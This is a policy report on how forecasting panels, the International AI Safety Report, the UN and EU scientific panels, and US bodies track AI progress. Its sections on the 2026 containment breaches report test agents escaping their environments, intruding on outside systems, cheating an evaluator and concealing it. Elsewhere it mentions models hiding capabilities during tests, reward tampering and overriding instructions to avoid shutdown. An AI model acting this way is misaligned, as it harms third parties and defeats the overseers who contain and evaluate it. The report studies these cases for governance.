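The choice of experts affects the answers, though their profession seems to matter less than expected. When the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on LEAP, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, against the 5% expected by chance. Who chooses to join and stay may matter more. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About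 half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. The high estimates of extinction risk may therefore partly reflect this self-selection.

Company leaders' forecasts did well in Todd's comparison, perhaps because the leaders had seen models that outsiders had not. They also have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. The AI Office can demand much of the same information from companies and could show some of it to forecasters under confidentiality rules.

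No AI regulator is publicly known to have commissioned a forecasting panel or based a decision on one, and neither is the EU's scientific panel. The nearest example in the EU is the projection of how many models there will be, which Erben and colleagues made for the Joint Research Centre. The synthesis reports written for governments collect other people's forecasts.

The AI Office could start cheaply with questions about the next six to twelve months, each tied to a decision it might have to take. For instance, it could ask when a freely downloadable model will match Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated networks, and begin preparing safeguards if the forecast date is earlier than a set cutoff. Within a year it would know whether its forecasters were accurate.

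## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Two international groups review published research on AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the UN's scientific panel on AI. Neither group tests models, advises a regulator, or has the power to demand information from a company. Their broad conclusions have held up well so far, but newer models made several of the Safety Report's specific findings out of date within about three months of publication.

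### How experts write the Safety Report

Governments asked for the Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government commissioned it, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to an International AI Safety Report press release. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026.

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes how it was written and reviewed. A team of more than 30 people writes the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early drafts. The combined draft then goes to advisers chosen by governments, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. They and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, have full control of the text, so no government can veto a finding.

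The companies that review the International AI Safety Report include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their staff can spot mistakes because they know things about the models that nobody else does. They also have an interest in how the report describes their products, so readers depend on the writers to resist pressure from them.

Bengio and colleagues list advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China but not the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models. Many American researchers still took part as writers or senior advisers.

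The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second covers only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable models, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. The narrower scope leaves more room for the questions that matter to a regulator of frontier models.

### Why yearly editions were too slow

Between the two editions, the team published two shorter reports, called key updates. The first, on capabilities, came out on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. Significant changes in AI can happen within months and sometimes weeks, according to a passage from the first update on the website of Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

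In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described AI's progress since January 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25%. The best score on FrontierMath, whose problems can take mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10% to 25%. In one study, the share of real software flaws that leading models could exploit at the first attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30%. These gains came largely without bigger training runs, which is a problem for laws that rely on training compute.

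The updates got some figures to governments much sooner than a yearly edition would have. The second edition, in February 2026, gave about 25% as a leading FrontierMath score, the same figure as the October update.

The October article also contained a sign of faster progress that the February edition made little use of. AI had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about 40 minutes in January 2025, and on tasks of over two hours in August. Tripling in seven months means doubling about every 4.4 months. The February edition based its projections on the six-year average, a doubling time of seven months. This was defensible, since two measurements are weak evidence for a new trend, but it made the projections too slow.

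### How quickly the findings went out of date

Later results from METR, AISI, OpenAI and the UN panel show how long some statements in the February 2026 edition remained accurate. The panel's figures come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026.

| February 2026 edition | Later result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time, and could manage several hours by 2027 | 3 hours 6 minutes (METR, for Claude Mythos Preview) | 8 May 2026 |
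| Experts see a 50% chance of a 75% score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 88% (UN panel) | By May 2026 |
| AI cannot carry out multi-day projects independently | A simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours (AISI, for Mythos Preview) | By May 2026 |
| AI cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 |

The rise from 30 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes is about 2.6 doublings, which took about five months. At seven months per doubling, it would have taken 18 months, until the middle of 2027.

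Models passed the experts' FrontierMath forecast years early. The comparison is inexact because the forecast covered only undergraduate-level problems, while the 88% score also includes research-level ones. This difference probably makes the forecast look more accurate than it was.

The finding on multi-day projects has held up better than the table suggests. Twenty hours is two and a half working days, but the model succeeded only some of the time and on a network easier than a real one, and many real projects are less tidy.

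Much of the delay comes from the publishing schedule. The second edition's newest evidence was about two months old on publication. If the next edition takes a year, that evidence will be about 14 months old before anything replaces it. The UN panel reports that METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 4.6 months. At that pace, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in two months and about 8 in 14 months.

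The report's findings about how hard it is to test AI have held up better than its scores. The UN panel repeated in July that models may recognise tests and hide what they can do, and AISI's experiments also suggest this. Bengio and colleagues call their report a static snapshot of a fast-moving field. Regulators can use it to learn which kinds of evidence to distrust, but will need to find current scores elsewhere.

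### The UN panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly created its panel through Resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. Minkara (2026) traces the idea to an advisory body that spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the panel's reports.

The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the 40 members, whose terms end on 11 February 2029. The United States voted against, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The panel still has two American members, along with two each from China and Germany and one each from 34 other countries, including Iran, Israel and Russia.

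The American objection fits the panel's mandate poorly, because members may describe evidence but not prescribe policy. It better fits how the UN presented the panel's work, because Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments advice that the panel itself could not have given. When he introduced the first report, he told them "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

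The panel must report every year, but governments need not respond to its reports and companies need not supply it with information. It must leave out military uses of AI, including the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Between reports it can issue short briefs on particular subjects, as it did in September 2026 after AI agents had escaped from test environments.

The panel's funding is less secure than its mandate. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, contributed money or other help. The secretariat acknowledges that it could not have done its work without them.

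### What the preliminary report found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue. By then it had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the report took about a month and a half to write and that its figures ran through May. This made its evidence more recent at publication than the Safety Report's. The UN says the first full report is due in 2027.

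The panel found that progress in capabilities had not slowed and was potentially accelerating. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, and the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. FrontierMath scores rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

Two of these starting points differ from those in the October 2025 article, which put the scores for early 2025 at about 5% on Humanity's Last Exam and 10% on FrontierMath. The two groups may have used different records of test results. Bengio helped to write both documents, but governments that read them will find different scores for the same month.

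The panel also used broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 tests into one scale, rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after that. After October 2024, METR's doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 months. These measures are better evidence of a general speed-up than any single test, although their results all depend on the same few models.

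The panel also reported that models remained unreliable at stating facts, carrying out complex projects with many steps, dealing with the physical world and working in many languages. It cited a study in which AI agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. Because models had improved since that study, the panel treated its results as a minimum estimate of what AI agents could do.

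In cyber security, the best score on a test of reproducing known software flaws rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel calls this a 1,000% surge, but its own figures imply an increase of at least 1,300%. The summary also compares today's jobs with those of 1945, while the main text uses 1940. These mistakes are minor, but they suggest that the members had little time for checking.

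### Where the evidence came from

The members relied on public sources, including test scores collected by Epoch AI, METR's measurements, academic papers (many of them preprints) and companies' own documents. Much of the passage on cyber security comes from Anthropic's and Mozilla's accounts of their own work. The panel acknowledges this weakness, warning that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and that without independent assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

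The panel also cites the Safety Report for several central points, including the evidence dilemma. Two members of the UN panel besides Bengio, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The two documents therefore provide little independent confirmation of each other on many points.

### The effect of seeking consensus

The panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, and the preliminary report records disagreement among outside experts. On the economy, for example, it presents both a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply.

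The panel's report does not show where its members disagreed. According to the United Nations disclaimer, the members broadly agree with the findings but do not have to endorse every point. The disclaimer does not identify any dissenting member or disputed passage.

Ressa told reporters that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. In the United Nations transcript of the launch, she calls the result "the minimum we all agree on". The warnings are more credible because the most cautious members accepted them, but readers cannot tell what the more worried members would have added. A consensus text can hide a well-founded minority warning, as can the median of a forecasting panel. Ressa also said without qualification that progress was accelerating, while the report describes it as "potentially accelerating".

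A reporter compared the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. The reporter said the IPCC had also mostly described the science thirty years ago, and that this approach had not worked. Bengio replied that mixing evidence with people's preferences distorts the evidence, citing the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary. People who had seen this had advised the UN panel to leave policy to the Global Dialogue.

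This is a good reason for keeping politicians out of the drafting, but it does not settle the reporter's doubt about whether an accurate description is enough to make governments act. Another reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups say that governments face an evidence dilemma. The International AI Safety Report says that acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel describes both risks in its chapter on governance, but only the risk of waiting in its summary, which is all that many officials will read.

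Timing determines how serious the dilemma is. Suppose researchers need m months to show that a new ability causes harm, a government needs r months to respond, and the ability spreads beyond control after s months. Waiting for evidence works only if

m + r < s

AISI's findings suggest that cyber abilities may spread in as little as four to seven months, the time open-weight models took to catch up with closed ones. Evidence of harm can take much longer to gather. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, during which the models keep improving. A harm that took as long to study and spread as fast as cyber abilities would be out of control before the first good study appeared.

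A government can improve its position by testing models sooner, preparing rules in advance or slowing the spread of an ability. The UN panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and suggests more realistic tests, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release. Bengio and colleagues stress planning for several possible rates of progress. A literature review can do little to shorten m because its authors have to wait for others to publish.

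The inequality also leaves out the harm a bad rule could do. A government that can easily reverse a mistake has less reason to wait than one whose laws take years to change.

### Who gains from a shared account

The reviews are most useful to governments that cannot test models themselves. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Officials in these countries can use the reports to check a company's claims or argue for a budget.

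A panel with a broad membership may also notice problems that a testing institute in a rich country would miss. The UN panel points out that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Safeguards designed around American or European users may fail to detect local crimes, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

The AI Office has less to gain because its staff can read the same papers, and the European Commission can demand test results that the reviewers never see. An independent account of what scientists accept could still help the office if a company denied a risk was real. But the UN panel's report covers seven broad subjects, from farming to child safety, and has only a few pages on what frontier models can do.

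Bengio and other contributors to the reviews also sit on the EU panel, where they can raise the findings. This is the most direct link between the reviews and an AI regulator, though the findings would still rest on public information.

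## How the expert bodies responded to the 2026 containment breaches

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The UN panel published an analysis of the incidents 52 days after Anthropic's disclosure, and the EU panel held a special meeting about them 70 days after it. Experts had described the danger in general terms months earlier, but the public learned of the breaches from the companies.

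### What the companies disclosed

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI outlines the OpenAI incidents in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. They happened between May and July, while OpenAI was training and testing agents on cyber tasks. The agents got past network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No person directed the individual steps.

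Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. That is an average of one every 25 seconds, too fast for a person to review each action as it happened.

The first disclosures were incomplete. By 23 September, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were also involved in an earlier incident in May, at the software repository RubyGems. Anthropic had first reported three affected organisations, but by then it was reporting four cases in which its models had reached outside systems.

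Besides publishing what had happened, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The office still depended on the companies to tell it that there was anything to look into.

### The responses in order

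| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach | – |
| 31 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations | 0 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 24 |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief | 52 |
| 23 September | Bengio briefs the UN Security Council | 54 |
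| 9 October | The EU panel holds a special meeting | 70 |
| October | The AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | 62 to 92 |
| 23 November | The EU panel discusses its future work on loss of control | 115 |

Counting from 31 July makes everyone's response look a little faster than it was. OpenAI's disclosure came some days before Anthropic's, and the first known incident was in May, at least 113 days before the UN brief.

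The European Commission responded publicly straight away. On 31 July, senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). The same day, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office and a whistleblower tool (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). It had presumably planned both for the start of its enforcement powers two days later. The whistleblower tool could matter for incidents like these because it lets staff report a breach that their company has kept quiet.

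The AI Office's August requests for information are harder to classify. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and notes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office asked, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

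That question clearly bears on the incidents, which may have influenced what the AI Office asked. But the Office would probably have sent a general round of questions without them. It had gained the power to demand answers only three weeks earlier, and most of the companies that received the question had not reported a breach.

### The UN panel's brief

The UN panel had promised in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) to publish short briefs on developments "as they arise", and its brief on the OpenAI incident was the first. The panel released it as an unedited advance version while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

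The panel could not demand evidence, so it relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research on how AI agents behave. METR's investigation gave it a source other than the two companies, but the panel still could not learn of incidents that nobody had made public.

Researchers had long thought that loss of control would require an AI system to have a goal its developers did not want, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Summing up the main finding in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three came together in a real system in the summer of 2026.

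The panel's immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. It considers it more serious that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Developers train agents by rewarding results that score well, so an agent can learn to get a high score in a way the developer did not intend (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

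How much the second lesson matters depends on whether better security would be enough. If weak containment was the only problem, companies could fix it with methods other industries already use. If training also produces agents that look for ways around restrictions, stronger containment might work only until an agent finds the next gap. The panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand and plan around them.

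The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. That is a fair reading of the evidence, since one set of incidents reveals little about the probability of something much worse. The panel's position still leaves regulators without a figure to plan with. The LEAP forecasters offer figures for AI catastrophes, but nobody can yet check them.

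The brief contains no recommendations, in line with the panel's mandate. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems, for instance through incident reporting. The panel also pointed out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern, which is an argument for pooling reports internationally. According to Uuk, by early October Finland, Norway and 20 other countries had called for an international body to monitor AI safety, and the EU supported them.

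Two days after the brief came out, Bengio went further than the panel could by calling for frontier AI to be licensed. He was speaking alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face at the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc reports that he told ambassadors the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". Listeners could easily have taken his call for licensing as the panel's position.

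### An objection to the brief

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel blamed the wrong party. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. If a company gives an agent a fixed goal, takes away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few norms, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They would rather hold the company liable than look for a technical fix, and they think that talk of "loss of control" helps companies advertise their models' power.

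Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel said it used words such as "cheat" and "try" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it compared the agents' written reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and described agents as willingly giving up a reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues say that such text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context, and is not evidence of intentions.

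The two accounts of the cause overlap. An agent that takes harmful shortcuts to a fixed goal is a standard case of what the panel calls misalignment, and the panel itself said that basic security had been neglected. The two sides disagree mainly about what should follow. The panel discussed liability but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Tucker and colleagues reply that liability is already reason enough to act, even without contested claims about catastrophe.

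A regulator can ask whether a company contained its tests properly without first choosing between these views of the agents' goals. The choice matters more for what the regulator does next, because a company fined for poor security may improve its security without changing its training methods.

### What the EU panel contributed

The European Commission called the special meeting of 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Virkkunen gave the opening remarks.

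The experts told her that leading companies were investing in increasingly powerful models without adequate security and safety practices. They also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, and they worried that many incidents go unreported. This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The panel has not published its own.

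The AI Office's questions seem to reflect the worry about unreported incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. It asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The European Commission says the panel contributed questions but does not identify which ones. The office also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk, and this too was on the agenda on 9 October.

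The panel seems to have worked quickly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October. If these are the requests the Commission describes, the panel supplied its questions within about three weeks of meeting.

The EU panel's contribution was narrower than the UN panel's but had more force, because the AI Office can fine a company that gives it a misleading answer. The UN panel had to rely on what others had disclosed. But anyone can read and criticise the UN brief, as Tucker and colleagues did. The companies' answers to the EU are not public, and most members of the EU panel probably cannot see them either.

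The panel apparently did not use its power to issue a qualified alert. An alert would have added little, since the AI Office already knew about the incidents. When the panel met again on 23 November, members were still deciding what to do first in several areas, including loss of control.

It is also hard to tell whether its panel made the EU faster. On 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer and competition regulator, sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny. The panel's value probably lies more in the quality of the questions than in speed, and outsiders can judge that quality only if the European Commission publishes the questions in full.

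### Whether the AI Act covers models in testing

The incidents happened before the companies had put the models involved on the EU market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, so the AI Office may not have the power to punish anyone for them. Euronews' headline, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), accurately describes the incidents as a test of enforcement.

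Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is a bit of a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

People at or close to the Commission have given different answers on whether the Act applies to models still in testing. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks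 during internal research.

These readings would give the AI Office very different powers. If the Act covers the whole lifecycle, the office could examine a company's containment before a dangerous test begins. On the unnamed official's reading, it would have to wait until a model had escaped and done something in the EU. That reading is easier to reconcile with the exemption, but it makes the Act poorly suited to preventing escapes. The argument about risk assessment might allow the office to act even when an escape did not reach the EU, but it leaves unclear how an activity the Act exempts can create a duty.

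The answers to one of the AI Office's questions could therefore determine whether it has a case. According to Euronews, the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU. The unnamed official used that breach as the example and did not mention Anthropic. If none of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had a connection to the EU, the Commission would have to rely on one of the broader readings.

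The EU panel could write an opinion about a model that is still in testing, but if Scannell is right, the AI Office could do little with the opinion until the model is released. California's law avoids part of this problem because it covers developers from the start of training.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission fines either company, a court may have to decide how far the exemption goes.

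### What experts had said beforehand

Bengio came close to describing the incidents about three months before the first known one. At a public session on the International AI Safety Report on 20 February 2026, he named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a key emerging risk. Such agents can work for long periods, use login credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, which reduces human oversight, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

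The UN panel gave a blunter warning in its preliminary report on 1 July. "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," it wrote, as quoted by the news outlet Rudaw. The panel added that evidence of such cases was accumulating, that AI systems in laboratory tests had overridden safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems were lacking. The UN's news service listed the warning about instructions among the panel's main points in *‘The science is here’* (2026), reproduced by Global Issues.

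The February warning came before OpenAI's agents began getting out of their test environments in May, but the panel's report came after. The panel was apparently unaware that the danger it described had already materialised. Its warning looked prescient to the public because the report came out before OpenAI's disclosure.

There is no public sign that either warning changed how companies ran their tests. Neither singled out a company or a kind of test, so both were too general to act on directly, and nobody had a duty to respond to them. It would have been more useful to warn that an escape was likely during tests of hacking skills, because testers have agents try to break into systems. A company could then have checked its containment before the next test.

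Even specialists needed more than a general awareness of the risk. AISI probably knew as much about these dangers as any government body, but it still had to suspend its riskiest cyber tests in August because of what agents did in one of them.

The February warning also looks better in hindsight than it could have at the time. Experts warn about many things, so after an event it is easy to find a warning that matches it. To judge whether a body is good at early warning, a regulator would need a record of all its warnings, including those about events that never happened, and neither panel has existed long enough to have one.

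The responses after 31 July were nearly all analysis after the fact, though this can still help prevent the next incident. Before a test starts, a regulator could check two of the three conditions Bengio described, by asking what the agent can do and what its environment allows. The third, whether the agent has picked up a goal its developers did not want, is much harder to check, especially if the agent's reasoning is becoming less visible.

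The AI Office's question about whether new models are harder to monitor is the part of the EU's response most concerned with future incidents. AISI published its own measurements of this on 2 December, while the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

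## United States: a federal testing centre, a Pentagon committee and pending bills

The companies behind the summer's containment breaches are American, but the federal centre that tests their models has no founding statute, no permanent head and about $15 million to spend this year. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. Federal law requires one group to track where AI is heading, but that group consists of senior Pentagon officials and advises no regulator. Two bills in the House of Representatives would require the testing centre to monitor AI progress. Neither has passed, and the current Congress ends in early January.

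### From safety institute to CAISI

The centre began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after an executive order by President Biden. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that it worked with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign partners on ways to measure risk. President Trump repealed Biden's order, but the institute continued within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

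In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. FedScoop reported that the centre would still evaluate AI models and remain the industry's main contact in government. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Most people still know it as CAISI.

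An administration can reshape the centre this easily because Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out. Its testing agreements with companies are still voluntary, although a June 2026 executive order asked developers for early access. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without giving a reason. The agreements may well continue, but outsiders now find it harder to tell which companies have them.

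### A small budget and fewer publications

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. It says the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts the British budget at eight times that. The comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

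CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The director of NIST has also led CAISI since then.

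The centre's staff have a much better reputation than its budget suggests, and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend. But since June the public has not been able to read their assessments of particular models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. In November, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

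Some of the centre's work still comes out through partners. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It is the first test from a partnership that Scale and the centre announced in February 2025. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified that a question might be dangerous.

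DualChem could be useful to a regulator because Scale kept the questions private, so developers cannot train their models on them. However, the test took 20 months to appear and covers only one subject. Scale has praised the arrangement, but it has a commercial interest in doing so because it builds tests and hopes to make more for the government.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Critics fear the White House will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

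The British case partly supports the second view. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, which seems to have increased the institute's influence. But AISI publishes much of what it finds, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers say. If CAISI reports to the White House and publishes nothing, nobody outside government can tell whether politics has changed its conclusions.

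### CAISI's part in the 2026 release decisions

In mid-2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A capability-testing centre exists to inform decisions like these, but Transformer argues that CAISI was only peripherally involved in either decision.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, the decision actually came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, several business leaders and David Sacks, the president's former "AI czar". Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the first White House discussions of Mythos. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, but it was the Treasury secretary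 and the chief of staff who pressed the department to help restore access to the models.

Transformer also looked at companies' published safety documents for their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found, but none that CAISI found.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Companies choose what to put in these documents, and they could not include anything CAISI had classified. CAISI also seems to have tested an Anthropic model only days before it went offline. Transformer thinks the results had little influence, but the timing is also consistent with the test having helped prompt the decision to take the model offline. Publishing the assessment would have largely settled the question.

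If Transformer is right, better tests alone would have changed little, because no official had to consider them. Its reporters heard that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was preparing. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether they were complying.

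### The Pentagon's steering committee

Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, is probably the only federal law that requires anyone to monitor the direction of AI development. It requires the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025).

The committee's most relevant task is to analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of AI models and related technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This analysis must cover several time horizons and include new kinds of chips and computing infrastructure. The committee must also assess where America's adversaries are heading with AI, and write a policy for how the Pentagon will evaluate and adopt systems more advanced than any that exist today.

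The law does not define AGI, so the committee has to decide for itself what counts as AGI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

The Pentagon committee is made up of officials rather than independent experts. The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the second-ranking officer of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it, and the other named members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, intelligence, purchasing and the budget. The Secretary may add representatives of defence innovation centres, which is the closest the law comes to giving outsiders a seat. The committee advises the Pentagon as a user of AI, and its section of the law gives it no power to demand information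 from developers.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The Deputy Secretary must report its findings to Congress's defence committees by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027, so it is closer to a temporary group with one report to write than to a standing body.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that, as of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time or whether the committee had held a meeting. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law doesn't require it to announce either step. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Secretary in March to ask for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

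Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or money of its own. Its members already have very demanding jobs, so they may send junior colleagues who can draft a report but cannot settle disputes between departments. However, similar committees have helped push the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems, and a deadline from Congress gives this one a reason to start.

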